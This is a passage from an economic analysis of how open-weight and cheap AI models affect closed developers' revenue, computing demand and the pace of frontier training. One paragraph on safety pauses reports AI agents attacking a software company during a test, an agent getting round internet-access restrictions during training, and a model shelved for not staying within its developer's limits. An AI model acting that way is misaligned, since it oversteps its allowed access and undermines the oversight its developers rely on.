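| April 2026 | 11% (later restated as 13%) | under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| September 2026 | over 71% | about 23% |

By September an average open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as an average closed one. Until June almost all the growth in open models came from cheap ones, mainly DeepSeek's, which were used heavily but brought in very little money. In July, however, K3 and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, accounted for the whole increase in open models' share of spending. Both cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's models. They were also the first open models on the gateway to do a meaningful amount of long, multi-step work, which until then had gone almost entirely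 to closed models.

OpenRouter, a second marketplace, had a similar split. Open-weight models accounted for about 60 per cent of its tokens in September but 26 per cent of the spending (Walker 2026, *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*). Walker works for OpenRouter, just as Vercel's analysts work for Vercel, and both companies gain when customers switch between models.

Vercel's data cover only requests made through its own gateway. They leave out people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude and companies that buy directly from a developer, so they may understate OpenAI's and Anthropic's business, as Cadena 3's *Jev se convierte en el modelo de IA más adoptado de Vercel* (2026) pointed out. Vercel's customers can also change models by editing a single line of code, which makes them unusually ready to switch. Vercel estimates spending by multiplying tokens by published prices, so its estimates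 don't reflect private discounts. However, its monthly shares understate the use of open models, because they count only four open-weight developers that serve their own models and leave out open models that other companies host.

The shift extends beyond gateways. The telephone company AT&T runs about 40 per cent of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year. Key4biz's *Le aziende Usa virano sull'AI open-weight*, which summarised reporting by the Financial Times, gave the dating app Tinder as another case. Tinder's AI spending rose from an annual rate of $1 million in January to $10 million in July, and its technology chief began sending some requests to open models to avoid another tenfold increase. A saving like Tinder's would not appear as a fall in a closed developer's revenue, because the developer loses a sale it would otherwise have made later.

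Developers' income can also rise while their share of spending falls. In July, the month Moonshot released K3, total spending on Vercel's gateway grew by 37 per cent. The four largest frontier developers' share of that spending fell from 95 per cent to 89 per cent, but their combined revenue from the gateway still rose by about 28 per cent. Part of the rise was unrelated to competition, because Fable 5 returned on 1 July after an American export-control order had kept it off the market for nearly three weeks.

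The revenue closed developers lose to open models depends on what customers would have done without those models, which neither gateway can observe. Suppose customers spent $100 on the gateway in September, $77 on closed models and $23 on open ones. If they would otherwise have spent the $23 on closed models, closed developers lost $23. If they would have bought the same number of tokens at closed developers' average price, closed developers lost about $189. If they would not have run those tasks at all, closed developers lost nothing. The highest figure is implausible, because few people would buy as much at eight times the price, but the range shows why open models' share of tokens is a poor measure of the revenue they displace.

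Vercel's remark that demand for K3 was "new rather than diverted" does not narrow the range, because it rests on a comparison with Moonshot's older models, whose use fell only slightly when K3 arrived. Customers could still have moved to K3 from Anthropic or OpenAI.

Nick Patience, a technology analyst, argued in *Patience on AI* that open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price (Patience, 2026). A customer who stays with a closed developer may have used a free model to bargain for a discount, in which case the developer earns less from the same number of tokens. Vercel's figures don't show this loss because they use published prices.

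### What closed developers earned

In October 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that its third-quarter revenue had reached $16.8 billion. Business Standard's *Anthropic's Q3 revenue jumps to $16.8 billion ahead of planned IPO* put the rise since the second quarter at around 45 per cent, down from more than 140 per cent the quarter before. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, but the revenue Anthropic added also fell, from about $6.9 billion in the second quarter to $5.2 billion in the third.

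Open-weight models are one of several possible causes of the slowdown. Meta and Microsoft, both large customers of Anthropic, had started to use more of their own AI tools, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. Anthropic also said that it had cut back sales to customers who used its models' outputs to train their own models. Those sales had supplied 5–7 per cent of its revenue. The cutback cannot explain much of the slowdown, because even if it cost Anthropic a sum equal to 7 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, revenue would have grown by only about 55 per cent without it. The price cut of 22 September also came too close to the end of the quarter to have much effect.

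Anthropic reported a gross margin of 85 per cent, meaning that providing its service directly cost 15 cents of each dollar it earned. It would struggle to charge so much more than cost if most customers regarded K3 as a good substitute. The company earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on computing of all kinds, which implies a computing bill of about $9.9 billion for the quarter. At most about $2.5 billion of that went on serving customers, if the gross margin includes all such costs. The other $7 billion or so presumably paid mostly for research and training. These figures are rough because, as Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* noted, Anthropic had not explained how it calculated its adjusted profit or whether its revenue included money that its cloud partners keep. Even so, they suggest that Anthropic was still spending a large part of its income on new models in the quarter that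 began two weeks before K3 appeared.

The fourth quarter will be a better test, and its early results are less favourable to the closed developers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Ramp, 2026) tracks what American businesses pay through Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending. In October these businesses' spending on tokens rose by 0.5 per cent at Anthropic and 2.1 per cent at OpenAI. A person who attended Anthropic's presentation said the company expected annualised revenue of $110 billion by the end of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated current annualised revenue at about $74 billion from the latest quarterly numbers, so Anthropic would need to grow by about 14 per cent a month for three months to reach $110 billion.

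Ramp's customers may not be typical, but the data point to a wider weakness for closed developers. One per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of the revenue that goes to OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of these businesses are in technology, finance and technical services, and many have venture capital funding. If they moved to free models, closed developers would lose income much faster than a survey of ordinary companies would suggest. So far their spending has stayed with the best models. Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra together accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October, slightly more than in September.

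Anthropic's share of spending on Vercel's gateway fell much more sharply. It was at least 61 per cent in every month from December to August, but about 32 per cent in a later Vercel report summarised by Clubic. Vercel values tokens at list prices, so Anthropic's own price cut would account for part of this fall. Some spending may also have moved to OpenAI, whose share had risen from about 9 per cent in December to nearly 15 per cent.

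Reports in September put OpenAI's annualised revenue near $70 billion, but the Financial Times later gave a figure closer to $50 billion, as Patience noted. Even the lower figure is about five times what OpenAI reported in June 2025, five months after R1's release.

### Whether cheaper AI needs more computing

After both releases, some analysts told investors not to worry about chip companies, because people would use much more AI as it got cheaper. This effect is called the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons. He observed that Britain used more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper power was worth using for more purposes.

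The effect of a price cut on demand for chips depends on why the price fell. Suppose a task occupies a chip for an hour, and a new method halves the time. Demand for chips then falls unless customers run at least twice as many tasks. But if a developer halves its price by accepting a smaller profit, each task still takes an hour, so any increase in use raises demand for chips. K3 may be closer to the second case. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, called the low prices of Chinese models a business choice and thought K3 needed about as much expensive memory as an advanced open model from OpenAI.

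OpenRouter's figures appear to strongly support the paradox. It handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025, at an average of $0.77 per million tokens, and 164 trillion a week by late September 2026, at $0.14. Weekly spending therefore rose about sixtyfold, from roughly $385,000 to $23 million, while the price fell by more than four-fifths.

Falling prices don't explain all of the 300-fold rise in tokens. OpenRouter was also gaining customers as its market grew, and models became good enough for work that nobody would have given them in 2025 at any price. Since February 2026 most of its tokens have come from software agents, programs that call a model many times to complete one job. Agents reread much of the same text at each step, and developers can store that text and charge less for reading it again. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens for this with Opus 5.5,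 compared with $4 for new text. Small models also use much less computing per token than large ones. For both reasons, the rise in tokens doesn't mean that demand for chips rose 300-fold.

In Vercel's figures for July, volume rose by 59 per cent and the average price fell by 13.6 per cent, almost entirely because customers moved to cheaper models rather than because developers cut their prices. With June's mix of models, the average price would have barely changed. The figures therefore show cheap models spreading quickly, which is only part of what the Jevons argument requires.

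According to Ramp's figures for October, the average price per million tokens fell by 21 per cent and AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent. If both figures cover the same purchases, use grew by about 29 per cent, barely enough to make up for the lower price.

A month in which prices fall by 21 per cent and usage rises by 29 per cent could benefit chip companies but reduce AI developers' profits. A developer that starts with $100 of revenue and spends $15 on serving its customers would see its revenue rise to about $102. If each token takes as much computing as before, the developer would also buy 29 per cent more computing, which would raise its serving costs to about $19 and reduce its gross profit from $85 to about $83. The Jevons effect can therefore increase demand for computing while leaving the developer with slightly less to spend on its next model.

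This makes the argument a good reply to Nvidia shareholders, but a much weaker one to Ball if he means only frontier training. It also raises a problem for the giveaway strategy, because companies that build data centres to serve cheap models can later use many of the same chips for training. A large supply of cheap models might reduce the profit from a frontier model, but it might also make the next one easier to train by encouraging companies to build more data centres.

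### The pace of the frontier and the safety pauses

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models that answer without extended reasoning, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 133 for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in September 2024. OpenAI's o1, whose way of working R1 imitated, reached about 142 in December 2024. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

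The index shows no sign of a slowdown after R1. The best score rose by about 8 points in the eight months between o1 and GPT-5, and by another 17 in the thirteen months after that. R1 did not cause the faster pace, which began with reasoning models several months before R1 appeared. The actual scores can't show how fast the frontier would have advanced without R1, whether by 16 points a year or by 12.

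It is too early to judge K3's effect on other developers from the index. OpenAI released Astra seven weeks after Moonshot announced K3, so OpenAI must have paid for most of Astra's training before the announcement. If K3 led a developer to cancel a training run in August 2026, the resulting gap in the index would appear in 2027.

These two episodes also involve the same few developers, and there is no group of similar companies unaffected by free models to compare them with. A researcher could compare kinds of work in which open models are strong with kinds in which they are weak. This would help estimate the effect on prices, but not on training, because a developer trains one general model for all of this work.

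Higher interest rates make later comparisons even harder. On 14 October 2026 poor inflation figures led investors to expect another rate rise, and shares in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to rent out AI computing, fell by 15.5 per cent. Patience reported that a data-centre company had postponed a share sale, partly because of higher rates. If capital spending falls in 2027, expensive borrowing may explain the fall as well as cheap models do.

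Safety pauses are the easiest events to mistake for an effect of K3, because they began within weeks of its release. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Path to Astra* that it stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, after its agents had attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September, one of OpenAI's agents got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI said it would stop all other training of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools, until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it did not reliably stay within OpenAI's limits in tests.

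In each case the developer gave a safety reason for pausing, and the incidents were real. Price competition might still have affected how much the pauses cost. Waiting costs a developer less if it expects little extra income from its next model, and more if its customers are about to leave. OpenAI halved some of its prices two days after the September incident, so a researcher who looked only at the dates could easily conclude that a price war had stopped the training.

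## Who can afford to give models away or sell at a loss, and who is driven out

A developer that publishes a model earns nothing from most of the people who use it, and one that sells access below cost loses money on every customer, so either needs another source of money. To slow the development of the most advanced models, it also has to outlast companies that would otherwise have built them. So far, the AI companies that gave up training large models when faced with cheap competition have mostly been behind the leading developers.

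### Why companies give models away

A company can profit from cheap models if it sells a complement, meaning something people use alongside them. The programmer Joel Spolsky explained in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V* that when a product gets cheaper, people buy more of its complements. Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and rents out computers to run them, and Nvidia publishes its Nemotron models and sells chips to run them. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, expected that if frontier models became interchangeable, profits would move to the applications built on them and to the chips and data centres that run them.

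Companies like Nvidia can afford to give models away for years, but they have little reason to slow anyone down. Nvidia earns more when more companies train models. A participant in a 2024 forum discussion noted that Nvidia would much rather supply 66 large training clusters than two. If its free models discouraged frontier training, Nvidia would lose orders and would probably stop publishing the models.

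A developer that has fallen behind gives up little by publishing its model, because few people would pay for it anyway. In return it gains users, attention and job applicants. But its model is usually worse than the ones the leaders sell, and in the earlier example, publishing a worse model cut a leader's income without reducing the leader's gain from upgrading.

A start-up can also spend its investors' money. Investors will accept years of losses to build up a base of customers, but they expect profits later. OpenAI raised billions of dollars even while warning backers of its for-profit arm to think of their investment as something like a donation, but its first investors could make up to a hundred times their money. A developer that planned never to charge for its models could not offer such a return.

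### Meta's record

Meta earns almost all its money from advertising, and it gave away strong models for longer than any other large American company. In February 2023 it offered its first Llama model to researchers under a non-commercial licence. Llama 2 followed in July. Its licence let most businesses use the model for free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users, including Meta's largest competitors, had to ask permission.

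Meta's reasons for giving its models away changed over time. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), it emphasised that outside developers would find faults in the models and that its own staff would learn how people used them. In July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, its chief executive Mark Zuckerberg published a letter that put more weight on independence. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes him as wanting to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". He was thinking of Apple, which charged developers fees and blocked some of Meta's products from its phones. Zuckerberg also wrote that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of using OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay* (2024).

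The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported that some observers thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to break the market open with a free model. Zuckerberg said that releasing Llama did not reduce Meta's revenue or its ability to pay for research, though it would for a closed developer (repeated in Fortune, 2025). The giveaway strategy rests on the same economic premise, but Zuckerberg was explaining why Meta could afford to be open. He did not say he wanted other companies to do less research, and Meta was spending heavily on its own research.

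In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg warned that Meta would have to be careful about what it published. Around the same time Meta formed a new research team, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and the company came to prioritize models it could keep private and charge for, according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*. The first of these, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 as a closed model.

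Four months later Meta changed course again. Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, reported that the company had published Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should beat Chinese ones. Nolan suggested that Meta also wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. PPC Land counted 6,542 words in the essay and no mention of advertising, the business that pays for the free models.

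Meta published the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. By then it had a stronger family of models, Muse Wonder, which it kept for its own paid services. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reported that in Meta's own tests Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark, against 85 for Kimi K3, though it did better than K3 at choosing and using software tools. The release put little new pressure on prices for programming, since a better free model had been available for months. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes the licence as having "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, but not all, use the model for free.

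Meta's record gives rivals only a weak reason to hold back. A rival that starts a training run today has to guess which free models will exist in a year, and Meta has changed its policy twice in about a year. Meta also now sells access to its best models, so publishing Muse Wonder today would undercut its own sales, which was not a risk when it earned nothing from models.

### What economic models of openness predict

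Meta's habit of publishing its second-best model fits a wider pattern. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared 86 language models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge marked out of 100. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish a new model for every 10 points by which it beat the best existing open one. Other things being equal, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely than other for-profit developers to publish a model.

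Habibi also built a mathematical model to explain the choice. In it, a technology company owns some of the businesses that can use a language model. If it keeps its language model closed, it can charge the other businesses for access. If it publishes, it permanently loses that income, but outsiders help improve the language model, so the company's own businesses earn more. The company publishes when its language model is only slightly better than the free alternative, because outsiders wouldn't pay much for it. It does better by charging once its lead passes a certain point. Medium-sized companies are the most inclined to publish. Very small ones stay closed because they own few businesses that would benefit, and very large ones because outside help adds little to what they can do themselves.

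This makes it less likely that companies will carry out the strategy for ordinary commercial reasons. In the 2024 analysis described earlier, a free model reduces the return on training only if it overtakes the model a leader is selling. Habibi's company would not publish such a model if it was also well ahead of the best free one, because charging for it would then be most profitable. Free models can still approach the frontier through small improvements, but a developer that wants to jump ahead of the leaders and give the result away has to do so at its own expense.

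Habibi predicts that small companies will stop developing new models once good free ones exist, while larger companies continue. He also finds that the leading closed developer should charge less than the price that would maximise its current income, because every customer who leaves for the open model helps improve that model. A leader that cuts prices in response to free models may therefore be protecting its position rather than giving up. His calculations use invented values to show the direction of each effect, and they leave out competition between closed developers, which matters a great deal in practice.

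*Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) estimates what companies gain from openness, using data on downloads and features of open models from developers including Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. It concludes that the immediate benefits of openness covered less than half its cost, and that companies accepted the loss because outside developers would help them build better models later. Having a hundred more developers build on a model was associated with an improvement of about 0.05 in the quality of its next version, on a scale from 0 to 1. This would be a large gain, since the typical model in the sample scored 0.17.

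The estimates are fragile. The one for later quality comes from only 62 observations, and Jamison and Yu could not directly measure what openness cost each company. They inferred the cost from the companies' choices, assuming that those choices maximised profit. If a company had published models to hurt its rivals or please its government, the method could have counted that motive as expected future profit. The finding that openness attracted fewer extra users as models improved is more robust. They estimate that the effect reached zero at a quality of about 0.43, possibly because the best open models are too large for most people to run themselves.

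### The theory of selling below cost

A company that sells below cost to drive out a rival normally waits until the rival runs out of money and leaves, then raises its price to recover its losses.

Suppose two developers have a million customers each, and each customer costs $5 a day to serve. If one developer makes access free and everybody moves to it, it loses $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. If the rival gives up after two years, the winner has lost $7.3 billion. It can then charge $15 a day, which is $10 above cost, and recover its losses in one year, as long as no new company enters the market and undercuts it.

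Economists have long doubted that many companies would sell at a loss to drive out competitors. In *Predatory Price Cutting* (1958), a study of Standard Oil, John McGee argued that the aggressor usually loses more than its victim because it serves more customers, and that it could often buy the victim for less. In *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (1990), Patrick Bolton and David Scharfstein described a case where predation is more likely to work. Investors cannot easily tell whether a company did badly because of its managers or its market, so they often make further funding depend on its profits. A richer competitor can push those profits down so that the funding stops. OpenAI and Anthropic are more exposed to this than Google because they need outside money.

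A developer that only wants to slow its rivals can skip the last stage, raising its price to recover the loss, because the delay is all it wanted. It also can't raise its price much without ending the delay. If it charged $15 in the example, anyone with an equally good model could make money by charging $14, and anyone with a better one could charge more than $15. Companies would again have a financial reason to train models, and they would start training again. The developer therefore has to keep losing $3.65 billion a year for as long as it wants the delay to last.

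That bill would probably grow. People use more of a service when it is free, and software agents can use a lot. If use tripled while the cost of each task halved, the developer would pay 50 per cent more. It could limit how much each customer gets for free, but heavy users, who provide most of the leading developers' income, would then pay a rival for the rest.

According to its accounts, Anthropic has a gross margin of 85 per cent, so it could cut its prices by 85 per cent before it lost money on each sale. Serving its customers cost at most about $2.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A competitor with similar costs would therefore spend up to $10 billion a year to do the same work for free, and several times that if use grew. Anthropic has $131 billion in hand, about thirteen times its computing bill for that quarter. It has promised to buy far more computing, and its investors might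 lose confidence long before the money ran out, but a competitor should still expect to fund the free service for years.

A developer that publishes its model's weights avoids the cost of serving customers, but it still has to pay to train each new model and be good at training them. A developer with enough money and talent to keep a free model level with the best closed ones is itself advancing AI, and its work could speed up the field more than its free models slow it down.

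### Whether the law would stop it

The US Supreme Court set the test for predatory pricing in 1993, in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco*. The cigarette maker Liggett had accused Brown & Williamson of selling generic cigarettes at a loss for 18 months to force Liggett to raise the price of its own. The court held that a plaintiff must prove both that the competitor's prices were below an appropriate measure of its costs and that the competitor had a realistic prospect of recovering the losses later. It reasoned that low prices are good for consumers if the losses are never recovered. Liggett lost because it could not show that Brown & Williamson, with about 12 per cent of the cigarette market, would have recovered its losses.

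A developer that never plans to recover its losses would therefore have a strong defence in federal court. Oddly, the law would give more protection to a company that wanted to stop its rivals' research permanently than to one that wanted to overcharge customers for a few years. A developer that publishes its weights would have an even stronger defence. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that giving Linux away was an illegal attempt to drive out competitors (*Wallace v. IBM*). The judges noted that nobody could raise the price of Linux later, because its licence keeps it free for everyone.

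State law is a bigger risk, especially in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters. California bans selling a product below cost, or giving it away, for the purpose of injuring competitors. Overheads count as part of the cost, and in 2010 a state appeals court held that a newspaper suing a rival under this law did not have to show that the rival could recover its losses. A developer that announced it was giving models away so that others would stop training would be supplying evidence of its purpose. It could reply that it was only matching a competitor's price, which the law allows. That defense might work, since K3 is already free. European law is also stricter than American federal law because it doesn't require proof that losses could be recovered, but it applies only to companies that already dominate a market.

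### Netscape

In 1995 Netscape's Navigator was the leading web browser, and businesses paid for it. Microsoft then released Internet Explorer and gave it away. Microsoft could afford to do this because it made its money from Windows, and it wanted to because it feared that programmers would start writing software for Navigator instead of Windows. It spent more than $100 million a year on Internet Explorer, and its browser team grew from a handful of people to over a thousand. Netscape's share of browser use fell from about four-fifths in early 1996 to about half in 1998. Netscape made Navigator free in January 1998, and AOL agreed to buy the company that November.

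Unlike most of the AI companies in this section, Netscape was at the frontier of its field, and its defeat eventually slowed that field. Microsoft released six versions of Internet Explorer between August 1995 and August 2001. With over 90 per cent of the market and no income from the browser, it then waited five years to release the seventh.

The same history gives three reasons to doubt the giveaway strategy. First, browsers improved quickly while Microsoft and Netscape were competing, so the slowdown came only after several years of acceleration. Second, the slowdown depended on Microsoft losing interest in browsers once it had won, whereas every company now close to winning in AI wants to build something more capable. Third, Netscape published its code before the company was sold. Some of its programmers worked on that code at Mozilla, which released the Firefox browser in 2004 and started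 to take users back from Microsoft.

Microsoft also had advantages besides a free product. It installed Internet Explorer on almost every new computer and used contracts to keep Navigator off them. An American appeals court found much of that conduct illegal in 2001 but did not object to the price. No AI developer has comparable control over how customers reach its rivals.

### China's price war of 2024

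In May 2024 DeepSeek released its V2 model at 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million input tokens, around a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Within three weeks, most of its large Chinese competitors had cut their prices. ByteDance undercut DeepSeek, Alibaba lowered the price of one model by 97 per cent, and Baidu and Tencent made some of their smaller models free.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, later said he had not meant to start a price war. The company's V2 model needed unusually little computing, and he had priced it slightly above cost. He thought the large companies that followed were losing money because their models cost more to run. If he was right, DeepSeek could charge less because its model was better designed, while the large companies sold at a loss to protect their cloud and internet businesses.

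01.AI is the clearest case of a developer that gave up training very large models. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google in China, founded it in 2023, and investors valued it at over $1 billion within eight months. Lee refused to join the price war, saying that everyone would lose. In January 2025 he announced that 01.AI would stop training such models, and much of the team that had trained them moved to Alibaba. By March the company was selling software built around DeepSeek's models to businesses.

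01.AI had been a strong follower. In October 2024 its Yi-Lightning model reached sixth place in a popular ranking based on users' votes, but OpenAI had already previewed o1 by then. Its departure probably had little effect on the frontier, since Alibaba gained experienced staff for its own large models and DeepSeek gained a distributor. Lee also had reasons besides the price war. He thought larger models were bringing smaller improvements, and that only the biggest companies could afford to keep building them.

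Baichuan, another Chinese start-up, turned to medicine. It built its M2 medical model of August 2025 on a free Qwen model from Alibaba, a former competitor. But Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Moonshot kept training large models. Moonshot survived a price war that was expected to ruin companies of its size, and went on to make Kimi K3.

Nobody knows how many strong models China would have produced without the price war. The price war may have pushed the surviving companies to look for cheaper methods, or they may have succeeded despite it. Low prices did concentrate talent in those companies, and two years later they were closer to the frontier than at the start.

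### Free subscriptions in India

In late 2025 American developers began giving subscriptions away in India. Google and the telephone company Reliance Jio offered Jio's customers 18 free months of Google's AI Pro plan, which includes Gemini. Those 18 months would normally have cost 35,100 rupees (about $400). From 4 November OpenAI gave a year of ChatGPT Go, its cheapest plan, to anyone in India who signed up.

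These offers look much more like ordinary below-cost pricing than an attempt to slow AI down. OpenAI and Google wanted hundreds of millions of people to get used to their products before asking them to pay. OpenAI can also recover the loss through advertisements, which it began testing in early 2026. The first free ChatGPT subscriptions end in November 2026, so it is too soon to know how many users will stay. Limits on use keep the cost down. At $1 a month each, serving 100 million people would cost $1.2 billion a year, and allowing unlimited use by software agents would cost far more.

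Jio had succeeded with free offers before. When it entered the telephone market in 2016, it gave away calls and data for months. Over the next few years several competitors sold their businesses, merged or went bankrupt, and Jio later raised its prices. India's competition authority rejected a complaint from Airtel, a larger rival, reasoning that a newcomer could not be dominant.

The AI offers have not had the same effect on local developers. In February 2026, three months after the free ChatGPT subscriptions began, Sarvam AI, one of the best known, unveiled two models it had trained from scratch. It had access to chips subsidised by the Indian government and sells mainly to businesses and public bodies, so it depends less on individual subscribers. Krutrim, another Indian developer, was already cutting staff in mid-2025, before either offer. Free subscriptions may still discourage Indian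 companies from building a chat assistant for the general public, because hardly anyone will pay for a local one.

Even if every Indian developer had shut down, the most advanced AI would have developed at the same pace. Sarvam's larger model has 105 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Muse Spark Open, which is behind the best closed models. If foreign companies had driven Sarvam out, its engineers would also have been valuable to those companies.

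### Improvements held in reserve

In the 2024 forum discussion about Anthropic's release of Claude 3 Opus, one participant described a cheaper way to deter challengers, in which two leading companies could hold back improvements. A company considering spending $10 billion to catch up would know that the leaders could respond by cutting prices or releasing a better model. That would leave it in third place with nothing to sell, so it would not try. The participant compared this to Intel and to Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines. Both earned large profits for years while potential competitors feared what they could release.

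In the running example, suppose a leader sells an $80 model and keeps a finished $100 model in reserve. A challenger could train a $90 model for $3 billion. If the leader had nothing better, the challenger could charge $10 a day more than cost and take in $3.65 billion a year. If the leader releases the $100 model in response, the challenger earns nothing and loses its $3 billion. The leader's threat to release the model is believable because releasing a finished model costs little and wins back customers. A threat to sell at a loss is less believable because carrying it out is expensive.

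But the reserve is expensive to keep. The leader has paid to train the $100 model, and it gives up the extra $7.3 billion a year it would earn by selling it. Another participant in the discussion doubted that Anthropic would ask investors for billions while promising never to release anything much better than its main competitor's products. A second leader makes holding back harder, because each can take the other's customers by releasing its reserve first. OpenAI and Anthropic released new models within an hour of each other in September 2026, which suggests that neither was comfortable holding back. They could agree to wait, but competition law might forbid it. In the 1960s the American government accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the carmakers settled the case in 1969 by promising not to conspire in this way.

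Intel is also a less reassuring example than it was, because a reserve protects a leader only while the leader can keep adding to it. Intel had years of trouble with a new manufacturing process. Its smaller rival AMD had kept working, and it released a much better range of chips in 2017 and took a growing share of the market.

For someone worried about dangerous AI, the strategy's greatest weakness is that the leader has to build the improved model before it can threaten to release it. The strategy could reduce the number of companies at the frontier and delay public access to new capabilities, but the leading companies would already have those capabilities, and their staff could use them to develop still better models. The threat is also not credible if the model is unsafe. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it had a more advanced model in reserve that it could not responsibly use against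 a challenger.

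## How releasing a model helps rivals catch up

A published model takes customers away from rivals, but rivals can also learn from it. In the running example, a free model worth $90 a day cut a rival's gain from training a model worth $100 a day to $3.65 billion, so a $5 billion training run lost money. If the rival can study the free model and train its own for $3 billion instead, the run is profitable again. Any saving above 27 per cent removes the deterrent. The 2024 analysis leaves this out because it assumes that a model's quality depends only on what its developer spends.

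The saving can be larger for companies further behind. The weaker company described earlier planned an $80 model that would bring in only $1.8 billion a year once a $75 model was free. Training it from scratch for $3 billion would no longer make sense, but improving the free model until it is worth $80 might cost only $300 million. The release would then lead the company to build on the free model rather than leave the market.

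Economists call knowledge that passes to competitors in this way *spillover*. How much passes depends on what a developer publishes and who receives it.

### What rivals can take from a model

The most direct way for a rival to catch up is to download the weights and train them further. This skips pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. In 2025 Nvidia made its Llama-Nemotron models by trimming and retraining Meta's Llama models, partly on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. In Nvidia's own tests, the largest one beat R1 on several benchmarks. Outsiders can also invent new techniques while adapting a model. Six months after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, researchers at Stanford built ControlNet, an addition to it that lets a user specify the pose or outline of a picture. They had to attach new layers to the network, which they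 could not have done with a closed model.

Large models are harder to build on. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Ji and Pedone in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Even at half a byte each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, more than any single AI chip can hold, and retraining the model takes far more memory than running it. The leading developers have the chips to do this, but they have the least use for the weights because they already have better models.

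A rival can also learn how the model works. Anybody with the weights can see the architecture, meaning the arrangement of the network's layers, because software needs it to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, closely followed the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, including a memory-saving method that DeepSeek invented. But the weights don't contain the training data or the training method. Other groups could imitate the way DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason because DeepSeek described it in a paper.

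IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) attributes the leading developers' advantage mainly to the work that follows pretraining, such as designing practice tasks, deciding what to reward and learning from thousands of failed experiments. Someone who downloads a model gets the result of that work but not the ability to repeat it. A developer that wanted to slow its rivals could therefore publish the weights without a paper on how it trained the model. This would affect prices as much as publishing both, but rivals would learn less.

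Releasing a model's weights makes distillation easier, which means training another model on its outputs. Rivals can distil closed models too, since any customer can save the answers. But with the weights, a rival can also see the probability the model gave each possible word, as well as its full reasoning, which closed developers usually hide or summarise. Nobody can cut off the rival's access to the model. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using outputs to build competing models, whereas R1's licence expressly allows it.

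A rival can also have a strong model write practice problems or mark a weaker model's attempts at them. The weaker model then learns by trial and error instead of copying answers. It could become better than the strong model, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

Finally, a rival's staff can use the model in their research, to write code or run experiments. Closed models are usually better for this because they are more capable. Open weights mainly help researchers who want to study a model's internals or change them.

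| What a rival does | With published weights | With cheap access to a closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Builds on the weights | Yes | No |
| Learns the architecture | Yes | Very little |
| Learns the training methods | Only if the developer explains them | Only if the developer explains them |
| Distils from outputs | Yes, with probabilities and full reasoning | Yes, until the developer notices |
| Generates tasks and marks answers | Yes | Yes, until the developer notices |
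| Uses the model for research | Yes | Yes, often with a better model |

Selling access below cost adds little to these spillovers, because outputs are already cheap compared with training. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude models. Those tokens would cost at most $2 million at Anthropic's price for Opus 5.5, which is $20 per million output tokens. A rival that can afford a large training run can afford this at full price, so its access depends on whether the developer is willing to serve it.

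### A model of who chooses to open

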